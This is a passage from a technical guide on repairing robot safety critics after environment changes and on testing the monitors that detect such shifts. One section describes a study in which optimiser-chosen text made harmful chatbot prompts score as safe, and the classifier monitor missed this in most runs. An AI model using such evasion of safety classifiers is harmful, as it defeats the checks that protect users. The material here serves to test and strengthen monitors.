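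After a deliberate recalibration, the raw chart would keep raising alarms about a shift the operator already knows about. A second chart with a new reference mean can detect further changes, while the original reference still measures the total drift. Tracking the total matters most for wear, because ten corrections of 3 cm may each look harmless but together move the braking point by 30 cm. The designer should set a limit on the total correction in advance, based on the room the robot needs for its work, and take the critic out of service for a more thorough repair when the corrections reach that limit.

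## Rebuilding the value function when recalibration is not enough

After a successful recalibration, the remaining errors are noise and look much the same at high and low speed, near the wall and far from it. If the errors still depend on the state, the value function has the wrong shape, and no single offset can correct it.

The braking robot's error on the wet floor is an example, since it grows with the square of the speed. The operator can look for such a pattern by braking the robot to a standstill from several speeds and comparing the average errors. Dust on the floor adds 9.4 cm to the stopping distance at 2 m/s and 2.4 cm at 1 m/s. If individual stops scatter by 3 cm, then with ten stops at each speed the 7 cm difference is more than five standard errors from zero.

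A correction that grows with v² is enough for this robot, but for a car in a bend the error may depend on speed, steering angle and sideways slip together. Correcting the output also leaves the backup policy unchanged, although the new conditions may require a different manoeuvre. In these cases the team needs a new value function, which it can look up, recompute from the old one or learn from new data.

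### Looking up a function computed in advance

If the designer knows which quantity will change, the critic can learn a range of conditions before deployment. In *Parameter-Conditioned Reachable Sets for Updating Safety Assurances Online*, Borquez, Nakamura and Bansal (2022) add the quantity to the state as a variable that stays constant during each run. With friction as a third input, the braking robot's critic could give the right value on both the dry and the wet floor.

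Their network trains on randomly sampled states, times and parameter values. One part of the training loss makes the value equal the margin at the end of the time horizon. The other penalizes departures from the differential equation that the value function must satisfy, the continuous-time counterpart of the recursion for V. Training therefore needs no recorded runs, but it needs the equations of motion for every condition in the range.

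In the first simulation, one vehicle tries to escape another, and the parameter is how sharply the escaping vehicle can turn. Training took 1 hour 15 minutes on one graphics card, only slightly longer than for a fixed turning rate. During a run, an engine failure cut the maximum turning rate from 5 to 2.5 radians per second, which put the vehicle in a state from which the pursuer could force a collision. The controller using the new rate began evading at once, and the vehicle was still narrowly avoiding a collision when the failure ended. The controller using the old rate kept heading for its goal, and the vehicle collided. This is a single pair of runs, but it suggests that a correct value function can help even when the pursuer can force a collision, because the right action can delay it.

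The approach extends to more dimensions than a grid can handle. Borquez and colleagues trained one function for a rocket and a drifting landing pad, with six state variables and one parameter, and another for three vehicles, with nine state variables and three parameters. They did not test friction or real hardware, and their networks have no formal guarantee.

The robot also has to measure the parameter. In the brake test, its speed drops by 0.20 m/s in 0.1 s, which gives μ = 0.2. If each speed reading has an error of 0.05 m/s, the standard error of that estimate is 0.07. With an estimate of 0.27, the calculated stopping distance would be 0.76 m, but the robot needs 1.02 m. It is safer to average several tests and look up the value for the low end of the plausible friction range. For a car in a bend, however, Sahin and colleagues found that underestimating friction could also cause violations.

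Sometimes no sensor measures what has changed. Nakamura and Bansal (2022), in *Online Update of Safety Assurances Using Confidence-Based Predictions*, use the confidence in a prediction model as the parameter. Their model predicts a human driver's steering and acceleration as a normal distribution, and they divide its variance by a confidence β between 0.03 and 1. At the lowest confidence, the standard deviation is almost six times the original. After each step, a Bayesian update adjusts β based on how well the high-confidence and low-confidence versions of the model predicted what the driver did. A network with 14 input dimensions then gives all the positions the driver could reach, and a collision check takes 3.7 ms on average.

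In one scene from recorded traffic data, a driver makes an unexpected U-turn in front of an automated car travelling at 21 m/s. With the confidence estimate, the car detected the danger 52 m before the stop line and stopped with moderate braking. Without it, the car detected the danger at 10 m and crashed, because it needs 22 m to stop from that speed even with its hardest braking. In a second scene, where a driver ran a stop sign, the detection distances were 48 m with the estimate and 6 m without it. Nakamura and Bansal chose both scenes because the predictor was likely to do badly there, and they tuned the lowest confidence by hand on the same scenes, so the results don't show how often the method would succeed in general.

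Their function describes where another driver may go, not how safe the car itself is. A safety critic could similarly take the width of the disturbance range as an input, and the filter would increase that width when residuals grow. This would cover causes nobody has identified, but it would make the filter more cautious.

### Recomputing from the old function

Most of the old value function often remains usable after the environment changes, so Tonkens and colleagues start from it and correct it on a grid of states. Their two basic algorithms, RefineCBF (2022) and HJ-Patch (2024), originally ran offline. The 2026 versions run while the robot is moving and account for new obstacles, weaker actuators or stronger disturbances as they appear. The old function can come from a neural network, which the algorithm evaluates at every grid point.

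All the algorithms use the rate at which V changes when the controller does its best and the disturbance does its worst:

H(x) = max over u of min over d of ∇V(x)·f(x,u,d)

Here u is the action, d the disturbance, f the new dynamics and ∇V the slope of the value function. If H is negative, the value must fall whatever the controller does. RefineCBF first lowers V to the margin ℓ wherever it is higher, and then repeats

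V_new(x) = min{ℓ(x), V(x) + Δ·H(x)}

with a time step Δ, until the values stop changing. If they converge, every state with a non-negative value has an action that keeps it safe. On the way there, however, the rule can raise values as well as lower them, and may briefly label new states safe that are not.

SafeAdapt-RefineCBF removes this risk by working in two phases. In the retraction phase it uses

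V_new(x) = V(x) + Δ·min{0, H(x)}

which can only lower a value. When the values have settled, the algorithm switches to the RefineCBF rule so that the safe set can grow again. Any change that might reduce safety sends it back to retraction.

The braking robot illustrates the retraction. With dry-floor values and wet-floor dynamics, H is −0.67·v, so at 2 m/s the value falls by 1.33 m per second even under full braking. The table uses steps of 0.1 s and ignores grid errors.

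| Updates | Value at 0.8 m and 2 m/s | Distance at which the filter starts to brake from 2 m/s |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | +0.46 m | 0.34 m |
| 1 | +0.33 m | 0.47 m |
| 3 | +0.12 m | 0.68 m |
| 5 | −0.04 m | 0.84 m |
| 11 | −0.22 m | 1.02 m |

The first update subtracts 0.127 m, exactly the residual that the brake test measures on the wet floor. Each later update extends the forecast by 0.1 s of wet braking, and the values converge once the forecast covers the complete stop.

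Since no value rises during retraction, no state can re-enter the safe set, and the number of false safe states can only fall. When the values converge, every state on the boundary of the set has an action that stops the value from falling, so none of the remaining states is false safe. The growth phase starts from that set and cannot add false safe states. If a crate moves from one side of a corridor to the other, retraction removes the crate's new position from the safe set, and the growth phase adds the old one back.

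HJ-Patch saves computing time by applying the retraction rule only where it is needed:

1. Mark the states whose value is close to zero as active.
2. Apply the retraction rule to the active states.
3. Keep the states whose value has fallen, add their neighbours on the grid, and drop any that are no longer near the boundary.
4. Repeat until no active states remain.

If HJ-Patch converges, it produces the same safe set as a retraction of the entire grid. It saves the most computation when a change is local, such as a new crate, because only the boundary states around the crate become active. Water on the whole floor activates the entire boundary, so the savings are smaller. HJ-Patch has no phase that enlarges the safe set, so if the floor dries, the robot keeps braking for a wet floor until something else restores the old values.

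### When the robot is already in a false safe state

While the safe set is still shrinking, the robot may be in a state that is labeled safe but will later be removed from the set. In the simulations of Tonkens and colleagues, the value function typically updated one to three times a second. At two updates a second, the state at 0.8 m and 2 m/s keeps its safe label for 2.5 s, and a robot at that speed covers 5 m in that time. The restrictions that followed the alarm therefore have to stay in place until the values have converged.

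Tonkens and colleagues suggest two further measures. The main controller can head for the nearest state inside the current safe set, or the filter can count the fall in V between updates as an additional loss of safety and react more strongly. The stronger reaction may require more braking than the brakes can deliver. The algorithms also assume that conditions stay constant for long stretches, so the computation could keep lagging behind if the floor keeps getting wetter.

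### Tests in simulation and on real robots

In simulation, a wheeled robot with four state variables discovered obstacles with a short-range laser scanner. Combining a separate value function for each obstacle led to collisions, because an action that avoids one obstacle may lead into another. Computing a new value function from scratch was too slow. RefineCBF was fast enough on a graphics card but not on an ordinary processor, where HJ-Patch avoided collisions in 9 of 10 runs. According to the logs of the failed run, the new values were sent to the filter late, which may explain the failure.

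The only methods Tonkens and colleagues tested on real robots were RefineCBF and its two-phase variant. The comparison robot ran the same software but received no information about the change.

| Test | Informed of the change | Not informed |
|---|---|---|
| A block falls into a wheeled robot's path | Reached the goal | Collided |
| A quadcopter meets an obstacle hidden behind another | No collisions in 10 flights | Collided in all 10 |
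| A quadcopter flies past a fan in a narrow passage | 9 of 10 flights succeeded | All 10 failed |

The outcome with the falling block was consistent over five trials. In the flights with the hidden obstacle, the values settled again in under two seconds. The fan test used the two-phase algorithm, and its one failure was attributed to uneven airflow.

The tests show that a value function can be updated in flight, but the robots had a lot of help. A motion-capture system tracked their position, obstacle and wind sensing was simulated, and the disturbance bounds for each fan speed had been fitted beforehand. The algorithms need a description of the change before they can update the value function. For the braking robot, a control chart must first detect the change, and further brake tests must then estimate the friction.

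The grid also limits the method to small systems. With 50 points per dimension, four state variables need about 6 million grid points and six need about 16 billion. The live updates used at most four variables. A designer can sometimes stay within that limit by describing a robot only by its position and speed, but a robot arm or a walking robot has too many state variables.

### Fine-tuning the critic on new data

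For such machines, the remaining option is to continue training the critic on transitions from the changed environment. One wet braking step shows only part of the critic's error, so training has to recompute its targets from the recursion many times before the full correction spreads from low speeds to high ones, as in the table of updates. The new data must cover the whole stop, because even a thousand recordings of the first 0.1 s would leave most of the error in place.

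Srinivasan and colleagues developed SQRL, an early method for transferring a safety critic to a new setting. It trains the critic where failures are tolerable, then uses it to restrict a policy learning a harder task. A simulated four-legged robot practised at 0.3 m/s and then learned to run at 0.4 m/s. It fell about 5% of the time while learning, about a third as often as a robot without the critic. In a simulated navigation task, the failure rate during learning was 1%. On a task of turning a cube in a robot hand, the critic reduced drops but also limited performance.

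The SQRL experiments also include the four-legged robot with more friction under its feet, which is a real change in dynamics. But the published algorithm updates only the policy in the second stage and leaves the critic unchanged, so SQRL is a precedent for reusing a critic but not for repairing one. Its safety proof assumes that the critic is exact and that its training covered the states and actions that come later. A critic trained on the dry floor would stay too optimistic on the wet one, and the policy would learn to rely on its estimates.

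Two details of its first stage are still useful for a repair. First, the critic learns from a small store of recent runs under the filtered policy, because runs under an earlier, reckless policy would lead it to overestimate the risk of careful actions. Second, the robot favors actions whose predicted risk is just below the threshold, because the critic learns the most from them about where the safety boundary lies. After a shift, the learned boundary is in the wrong place, so these runs belong in a test area where failures do no damage.

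*Safe Continual Reinforcement Learning in Non-stationary Environments* (2026) and *Safe Continual Reinforcement Learning under Nonstationarity via Adaptive Safety Constraints* (2026) cover safe continual reinforcement learning, in which agents keep learning as conditions change. Before adopting such a method, a team should check whether it retrains the safety critic or only the policy that the critic restricts. The team should also check how retraining affects the critic's values where conditions haven't changed, because training a network on one wet aisle can alter its values for the dry ones.

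### Choosing a route

| | Look up | Recompute | Fine-tune |
|---|---|---|---|
| Needed after the alarm | A measurement of the changed parameter | A model of the new dynamics, or a new map | Many transitions, including complete stops |
| Time | Milliseconds, after hours of training in advance | Seconds | Data collection plus training |
| Size of system | 12 dimensions in simulation, including parameters | 4 state variables in live updates | No grid limit; SQRL used a simulated hand with 24 joints |
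| Guarantee | None for the learned function | Safe after convergence, if the model and bounds are right | None |
| Main weakness | Changes nobody anticipated | Large systems | Needs risky data |

Looking up a value function prepared in advance is best for changes in friction, payload and wind, which a designer can foresee, because no other method is fast enough to help during the approach on which the robot notices the change. Recomputing is better for new obstacles, which come in too many shapes and positions to train for. If the grid is small enough, a team can also combine the two by looking up the value function for the nearest known condition and refining it. I would leave fine-tuning for machines too complex for a grid and changes that no parameter describes.

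### Keeping or discarding old data

Old data can make a retrained critic underestimate stopping distances. Suppose the robot has recorded wet braking only between 2 and 1 m/s, and the training set still contains dry braking below 1 m/s. The critic then learns to treat the floor as wet above 1 m/s and dry below it. It predicts a stopping distance of 0.85 m from 2 m/s, which is 17 cm too short for the wet floor. If wet and dry transitions are equally common at every speed, the critic learns an average floor with μ = 0.4 and predicts 0.51 m, half the distance needed on the wet floor. More training cannot fix this, because the critic's inputs are the same on both floors. Either the critic needs friction as an input, or the dry braking data must be removed.

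How much old data to discard depends on what changed. If a crate has moved, the recorded motion is still valid and only the margins have to be recalculated from the new map. If a range sensor now reads 0.5 m too far, the operator can correct the readings. After a change in friction, data from hard braking on the old floor are misleading, but data from cruising and gentle braking remain usable because they look the same as before. Old data are worth archiving with a note of the conditions, since those conditions may return, for example when a wet floor dries.

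*Compositional Reachset-Conformant Modeling for Managing Uncertainty in the Development of Cyber-Physical Systems* (Lützow, Urbano et al., 2026) describes a middle option between keeping the old model and discarding it, suited to gradual or partial changes. Its models predict a range of behaviour instead of a single path, using a set W of possible disturbances and model errors that is just large enough to explain the recorded runs. When new runs arrive, the updated set W′ must explain all of them and also contain λ·W, the old set shrunk by a factor λ between 0 and 1. With λ = 1 the old data keep their full weight, and with λ = 0 they are ignored. If the system has changed but no new runs exist yet, the engineer enlarges W by judgement, without any statistical guarantee.

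This rule reacts quickly to danger and slowly to improvement. Suppose the robot's model allows friction to differ from 0.6 by up to 0.1. One wet approach with μ = 0.2 immediately raises this bound to 0.4. If the floor then dries and the model updates after every approach, the bound takes 14 approaches to shrink back to 0.1 with λ = 0.9, and 138 with λ = 0.99. RefineCBF can use the lowest friction the bound allows directly as the worst case.

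Lützow and colleagues tested the rule on a test bench for car brakes after doubling a gain in the pressure controller. They had six earlier runs and one new run, so they chose λ = 0.99 to avoid relying on a single recording. The old model failed to cover part of the faster pressure rise, between 0.2 and 0.4 s after the start. The update widened the bound on the braking-torque error from 0.27 to 0.73, and the model then covered the whole run, as the method ensures.

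Covering a run that the model has already used says little about the next one. When the update keeps all the old data and nothing has changed, the expected probability of covering a new run is at least

1 − p/(n+1)

where p is the number of fitted bounds and n the number of runs. With six bounds and the six original runs, that is only 14%, and a guarantee of 95% would take 119 runs. All of them must also come from the same conditions as the run to be predicted, so after a sudden change the count starts again at zero. Until the new runs are numerous enough, the old data can make the model more cautious, but they cannot show that it is right.

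## Testing the monitor before deployment and after each repair

A monitor can raise false alarms, and it can miss a real change or detect it too late. Operators soon notice false alarms because each one stops the machine. Missed or late detections may go unnoticed until an accident, so a team has to test for them by deliberately changing the environment before deployment and after every repair.

### A test protocol

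For the braking robot, the team can run the test first in simulation and then on an open floor where a line replaces the wall:

1. Freeze the critic, the filter, the reference data and the alarm limit, and write down what result will count as a pass.
2. Choose several kinds of shift and several sizes of each, plus some harmless changes that should not cause an alarm.
3. Run the monitor under normal conditions, then start the shift at a random time.
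4. Repeat the run without the shift, using the same route, speeds and starting positions, and in simulation the same random noise.
5. Continue each run to a fixed end, such as 50 approaches after the shift, and record the time of every alarm and every failure.

The best measure of a shift's size is the safety margin it removes. Lowering the friction coefficient from 0.6 to 0.55, 0.47, 0.3 or 0.2 lengthens the robot's stopping distance at 2 m/s by 3, 9, 34 or 68 cm, respectively. The tests should include changes in dynamics, disturbances, hazards and observations, because detecting one kind of shift is little evidence that the monitor can detect the others. For example, a residual monitor that detects a wet floor immediately will still miss an unmapped crate.

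An alarm before the shift is false, even if the shift begins one sample later. The paired run without a shift helps identify alarms that would have come anyway. A CUSUM that averages one false alarm in 338 approaches raises at least one false alarm in about 14% of 50-approach runs. Without the paired runs, a shift that the chart cannot detect would seem to have a detection rate of about 14%.

Delay statistics have to include runs in which the monitor never raised an alarm. Suppose that seven of ten runs raise an alarm after 4, 5, 6, 6, 8, 11 and 19 approaches, and the other three end after 50 without one. The average of the seven is 8.4 approaches, which leaves out the three misses. Counting each miss as 50 gives an average of 20.9, but the true average is higher by an unknown amount. The median of all ten, 9.5, is exact because it does not depend on how long the slowest runs would have taken.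 A fair summary is that 70% of runs raised an alarm within 50 approaches, and the median delay across all ten runs was 9.5.

If a flat battery ends a run before any alarm, standard survival analysis can still include the run as one with no alarm up to that point. A collision before the alarm counts as a miss. The team should also let the alarm trigger the real response in some runs, because detection and response together have to fit within the time budget.

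### What a clean test proves

If a monitor gives a false alarm in a share p of runs, the probability of n independent runs without one is (1−p)ⁿ. The largest p that would still produce a clean test at least 5% of the time is

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

which is roughly 3/n.

| Runs without a false alarm | False-alarm rate still possible at 95% confidence |
|---|---|
| 20 | 13.9% |
| 40 | 7.2% |
| 100 | 3.0% |
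| 299 | 1.0% |
| 2,995 | 0.1% |

If one false alarm occurs during the test, showing that the rate is below 3% takes 157 runs instead of 100. For a monitor that runs continuously, a test with no false alarms supports an average run length (ARL) of about a third of the test's duration. Demonstrating a rate of one false alarm per 100 days would therefore take 300 days without a false alarm, or six days with a fleet of 50 robots whose false alarms are independent.

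Small samples limit claims about detection in the same way. If a monitor detects a shift in 20 of 20 runs, its true detection rate could still be as low as 86%. These calculations also assume that the runs are independent. A hundred simulated runs that reuse one recorded afternoon provide much less evidence than runs from a hundred separate afternoons.

### A worked case with 800 runs

Leong (2026), in *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers*, carried out much of this protocol on text classifiers that score chatbot prompts from 0 (harmless) to 1 (harmful). Monitoring these classifiers is similar to monitoring safety critics. The monitor used the Kolmogorov–Smirnov window test to compare the latest 100 or 200 scores with a fixed reference.

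Leong tested 800 combinations of four classifiers, five kinds of shift, two window lengths and 20 random seeds. Each combination had a control run of 500 harmless prompts and a shifted run of 500 harmless prompts followed by 300 from a changed source, such as paraphrased harmful requests or known attempts to trick a chatbot.

| First alarm in the shifted run | Control run | Cells |
|---|---|---|
| After the shift | No alarm | 694 |
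| After the shift | Alarm | 38 |
| Before the shift | No alarm | 61 |
| Before the shift | Alarm | 7 |

Every shifted run raised an alarm at some point, so counting any alarm as a detection would give a detection rate of 100%. The rate falls to 91.5% if runs with alarms before the shift don't count as detections, and to 86.8% if the control run must also raise no alarm.

The false-alarm rate in the control runs ranged from 2.0% to 9.5%, depending on the classifier. Leong set each threshold at the 97th percentile of the highest values from 50 unshifted runs, so a few extreme runs determined it. One of those 50 runs also contained the same 500 prompts as every control, which means the controls were not an independent check.

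With the shorter window, validated detections took 39.7 prompts on average. Across both windows, the mean for individual pairs of classifier and shift ranged from 23.5 to 93.9 prompts. Leong's confidence intervals show how precisely these means are known, but an operator with a fixed time limit needs to know how much single runs vary. The interval widths imply a standard deviation of roughly 5 prompts for the fastest pair and 40 for the slowest.

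The treatment of excluded cells also affected the conclusions. Among the validated detections, 18.6% of the variation in delay came from particular pairings of classifier and shift. When Leong gave all 106 excluded cells a long artificial delay, as if the monitor had missed the shift, this share fell to 2 or 3%. None of the 106 was a missed shift, so Leong treats the calculation only as a stress test. Early alarms should be counted as false alarms, and assigning them a long delay confuses them with missed shifts.

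### Changed scores and wrong scores

Leong's reference prompts were harmless and the shifted prompts were mostly harmful, so even a perfect classifier would have produced different scores and set off the alarm. The 86.8% detection rate is therefore for constructed changes in the scores and does not measure how often the monitor detects a loss of accuracy.

A smaller test, closer to a real failure, used 22 harmful prompts with added text that an optimiser had chosen to make one classifier score them as safe. The monitor on that classifier missed the change in 38 of 40 runs because the wrong scores looked like those of ordinary harmless prompts. A monitor on the distribution of a critic's scores would miss water on the floor for the same reason. The test shifts must therefore include some that make the critic wrong while its output looks normal.

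Ordinary variety in the inputs can also cause false alarms. When Leong replaced the uniform harmless prompts with a mixture that included computer code, fiction and longer conversations, one classifier's false-alarm rate rose from 4.3% to 23.4%. Setting new thresholds using the mixed prompts lowered it to 2.6%. For a robot, the unshifted runs should cover different loads, battery levels and times of day.

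Several faults in the experiment show that the test software needs testing too. In one case, the software cut every text to 1,000 characters, which removed the harmful passage from 200 of the 300 prompts for one kind of shift, so the monitor was detecting harmless filler in those prompts. On a test floor, measuring the friction separately guards against a similar fault by confirming that the intended shift took place.

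Leong also found an error in the formula for the test statistic. Correcting it moved the alarm in 92 of the 800 cells, although the number of validated detections changed only from 693 to 694. An intermediate version of a second monitor, a betting test, let each bet depend on the sample it was betting on. Leong did not use this version for any published result. On fair coin tosses, it gave a false alarm in 40% of 500-step runs, compared with 0.7% for the corrected version. Testing a monitor on simulated data with no shift reveals such errors within minutes.

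Comparisons between monitors also need equal conditions, including the same number of reference scores. In one test with a weak, gradual shift, the betting test detected all 10 changes using 500 reference scores, while the window test detected only 4 using 100. With 500 scores each, both detected all 10, and the window test was faster, taking 72 prompts on average compared with 123 for the betting test.

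### An adaptation step that fails silently

After an alarm, Leong's system was designed to correct the safety classifier's error bounds with a weighted conformal method, which requires density ratios. To estimate these ratios, the system trained a second classifier to distinguish old prompts from new ones, using the 768 to 4,096 numbers with which each safety classifier represents a text. With so many numbers per example and only 300 old and 200 new examples, the second classifier could separate the two groups perfectly for three of the four safety classifiers. In those cases, the system treated every old example as irrelevant to the new conditions.

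The software did not allow weights below 0.1, so it gave all 300 old examples a weight of 0.1. Equal weights are almost the same as no weighting. Nothing signalled an error, and the effective sample size, a common quality check, was 300 out of 300, which normally looks ideal.

For one kind of shift, Leong compressed the representation to 32 numbers before estimating the ratios. The method's bounds then contained the correct label in 89% of cases for one classifier, up from 56%, and in 90% for another, up from 69%, against a target of 90%. However, all the old examples were harmless and all the new ones were labelled harmful, which is a larger change than the method's theory allows.

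A team can catch this failure by counting the weights that sit at their permitted minimum or maximum. It can also split unshifted data at random into pretend old and new sets, for which the weights should be nearly equal. When Leong did this for one of the three affected classifiers, 30% of the weights still fell to the minimum. The second classifier was 94% accurate on its training examples but close to guessing on others, so it had memorised noise.

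### Detectors outside their specialty

Earlier work had shown how much a result depends on the choice of test shift. Nasvytis and colleagues (2024) set the noise in their benchmark at levels that reduced the agent's reward by about 1%, 25% and 50%. They trained an agent at each level, so the noise was part of its normal environment. At a random point, they changed only the noise's correlation over time and kept its strength the same.

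They compared DEXTER, the time-series detector described earlier, with one that measures a dynamics model's errors, using a CUSUM for both. The table gives results for a simulated cart balancing a pole. The score is the probability that the detector rates an abnormal step as more abnormal than a normal one, so random guessing gives 0.50.

| Change | Dynamics model: score, steps to alarm | DEXTER: score, steps to alarm |
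|---|---|---|
| Medium sensor noise becomes correlated from step to step | 0.60, 133 | 0.89, 13 |
| Small change in the effect of actions | 0.59, 153 | 0.76, 45 |
| Large change in the effect of actions | 0.94, 1.7 | 0.64, 50 |

A test with only large changes would favour the dynamics model, and a test with only correlated noise would favour DEXTER. Nasvytis and colleagues suggest combining the two methods. When they calculated average detection time, they counted undetected episodes at the maximum episode length, about 200 steps. An average close to 200 therefore means the detector missed nearly every change, but it is easy to mistake for slow detection unless the detection rate is reported with it. All their tests were in simulation.

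*SAFECAST* (Rajaprakash, Prajapati and colleagues, 2026) tries to prepare a monitor for shifts in advance. The monitor predicts whether a robot will fail its task, rather than whether the environment has changed. It uses the internal state of a policy that turns camera images and written instructions into movements. An existing method, SAFE, used normal runs to train this kind of monitor and set its thresholds. SAFECAST adds runs with distracting objects and reworded instructions to both steps.

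The measure was F1, which combines the share of alarms that were correct with the share of failures caught. On a real robot arm with one policy, F1 rose from 0.41 to 0.54, but a monitor that always predicts failure would have scored 0.73 because about 58% of the runs failed. With a second policy, SAFECAST scored 0.81, compared with 0.75 for SAFE and 0.77 for always predicting failure. These scores are averages over nine thresholds, several of which would give more false alarms than an operator could accept. A test report should include a monitor that always predicts failure as a baseline, and compare monitors at a false-alarm rate that operators would accept.

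The monitor generally did worse when Rajaprakash and colleagues added changes in lighting, table texture and other features to the two original kinds of shift. They also warn that it may fail on shifts unlike those used to build it. A team that builds a monitor with artificial shifts should therefore keep some kinds only for testing.

### Resetting the monitor after a repair

The residual's old mean and spread, 0.010 m and 0.030 m for the robot's brake tests, no longer fit a repaired critic. If the new critic is more cautious and its residual averages −0.030 m with the same spread, normal operation appears on the old chart as 1.33 standard deviations better than expected. Dust that adds 0.038 m only brings the residual back to about the old normal level, so the CUSUM with a limit of 4 takes roughly 530 approaches to raise an alarm, instead of 6. If the new critic's residual averages +0.030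 m, the same chart gives a false alarm about every 16 approaches.

Different changes require different parts of the monitor to be set again.

| Change | What the team has to renew |
|---|---|
| Constant offset or new filter limit | Reference data for the states the robot now visits, and the check of the offset against actual margins |
| New or retrained critic | Mean, spread and alarm limit in every region, then the shift tests |
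| New main controller or route | Reference data, even if the critic is the same |
| New sensor or image processing | Everything above, plus the reference for the dynamics-model errors |

The team can often shorten the wait by running the new critic on recorded transitions. These must come from the current environment and from states the robot will keep visiting, and the critic must not have trained on them. The speed cap from the alarm can stay in place until the team has enough of these transitions.

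The shift tests need repeating after each repair because a larger normal spread makes the same shift harder to detect. *Who Improves the Robot?* recommends testing the old and the updated system under both stable and changing conditions. If the new critic does worse on an unchanged dry floor, the repair is at fault, but if both critics get worse on a floor that is still changing, the environment is more likely the cause. The survey also recommends testing immediately after an update, since a later average can hide early failures.

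Each round of testing needs fresh runs. A monitor with an actual false-alarm rate of 3% has about a 5% chance of getting through 100 clean runs without a false alarm. If a team tests five such monitors, each on its own 100 runs, the chance that at least one passes is about 22%. Reusing the same runs adds another risk, because the team starts to adjust the monitor to the peculiarities of those runs.

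### Fewer alarms from a higher limit

Frequent alarms put pressure on an operator to raise the limit, which reduces true alarms as well as false ones. If a lasting shift of one standard deviation is present and the CUSUM restarts after every alarm, raising the limit from 4 to 11.8 reduces alarms from about 120 to about 42 per 1,000 approaches. The critic is just as wrong as before, and in the earlier example the same change nearly triples the expected number of collisions before the first alarm. This would look like an improvement in a record that shows only alarms or stops.

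The operator should raise the alarm limit only if runs under verified normal conditions produce more false alarms than intended. Even then, the operator should first check whether the mean and spread are out of date. Replaying the recorded shift tests with the new limit shows how much later each alarm would have come. The operator should also track quantities that do not depend on the limit, such as the average raw residual and the smallest distance the robot keeps from the wall in standard brake tests. If these get worse while alarms become rarer, the higher limit is hiding a loss of safety.

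### Checklist for judging a monitor built by others

- Which signal does it use, and which dangerous shifts would leave that signal unchanged?
- Did the developers measure its performance on this machine and this version of the critic, or on another system?
- Are the reference data, the runs that set the limit and the test runs separate, and do they include normal variety?
- How many independent unshifted runs were there, and what false-alarm rate do they still allow?
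- Did alarms before the shift count as false, and did each shifted run have an unshifted partner?
- What share of each kind and size of shift did it detect, and how long did the slowest runs take, including those with no alarm?
- Did the test shifts make the critic wrong, or did they only change its inputs or scores?
- Does the alarm leave enough time for the fallback to work, and did anyone test the two together?
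- What has changed since the last test, and who may raise the limit, on what evidence?
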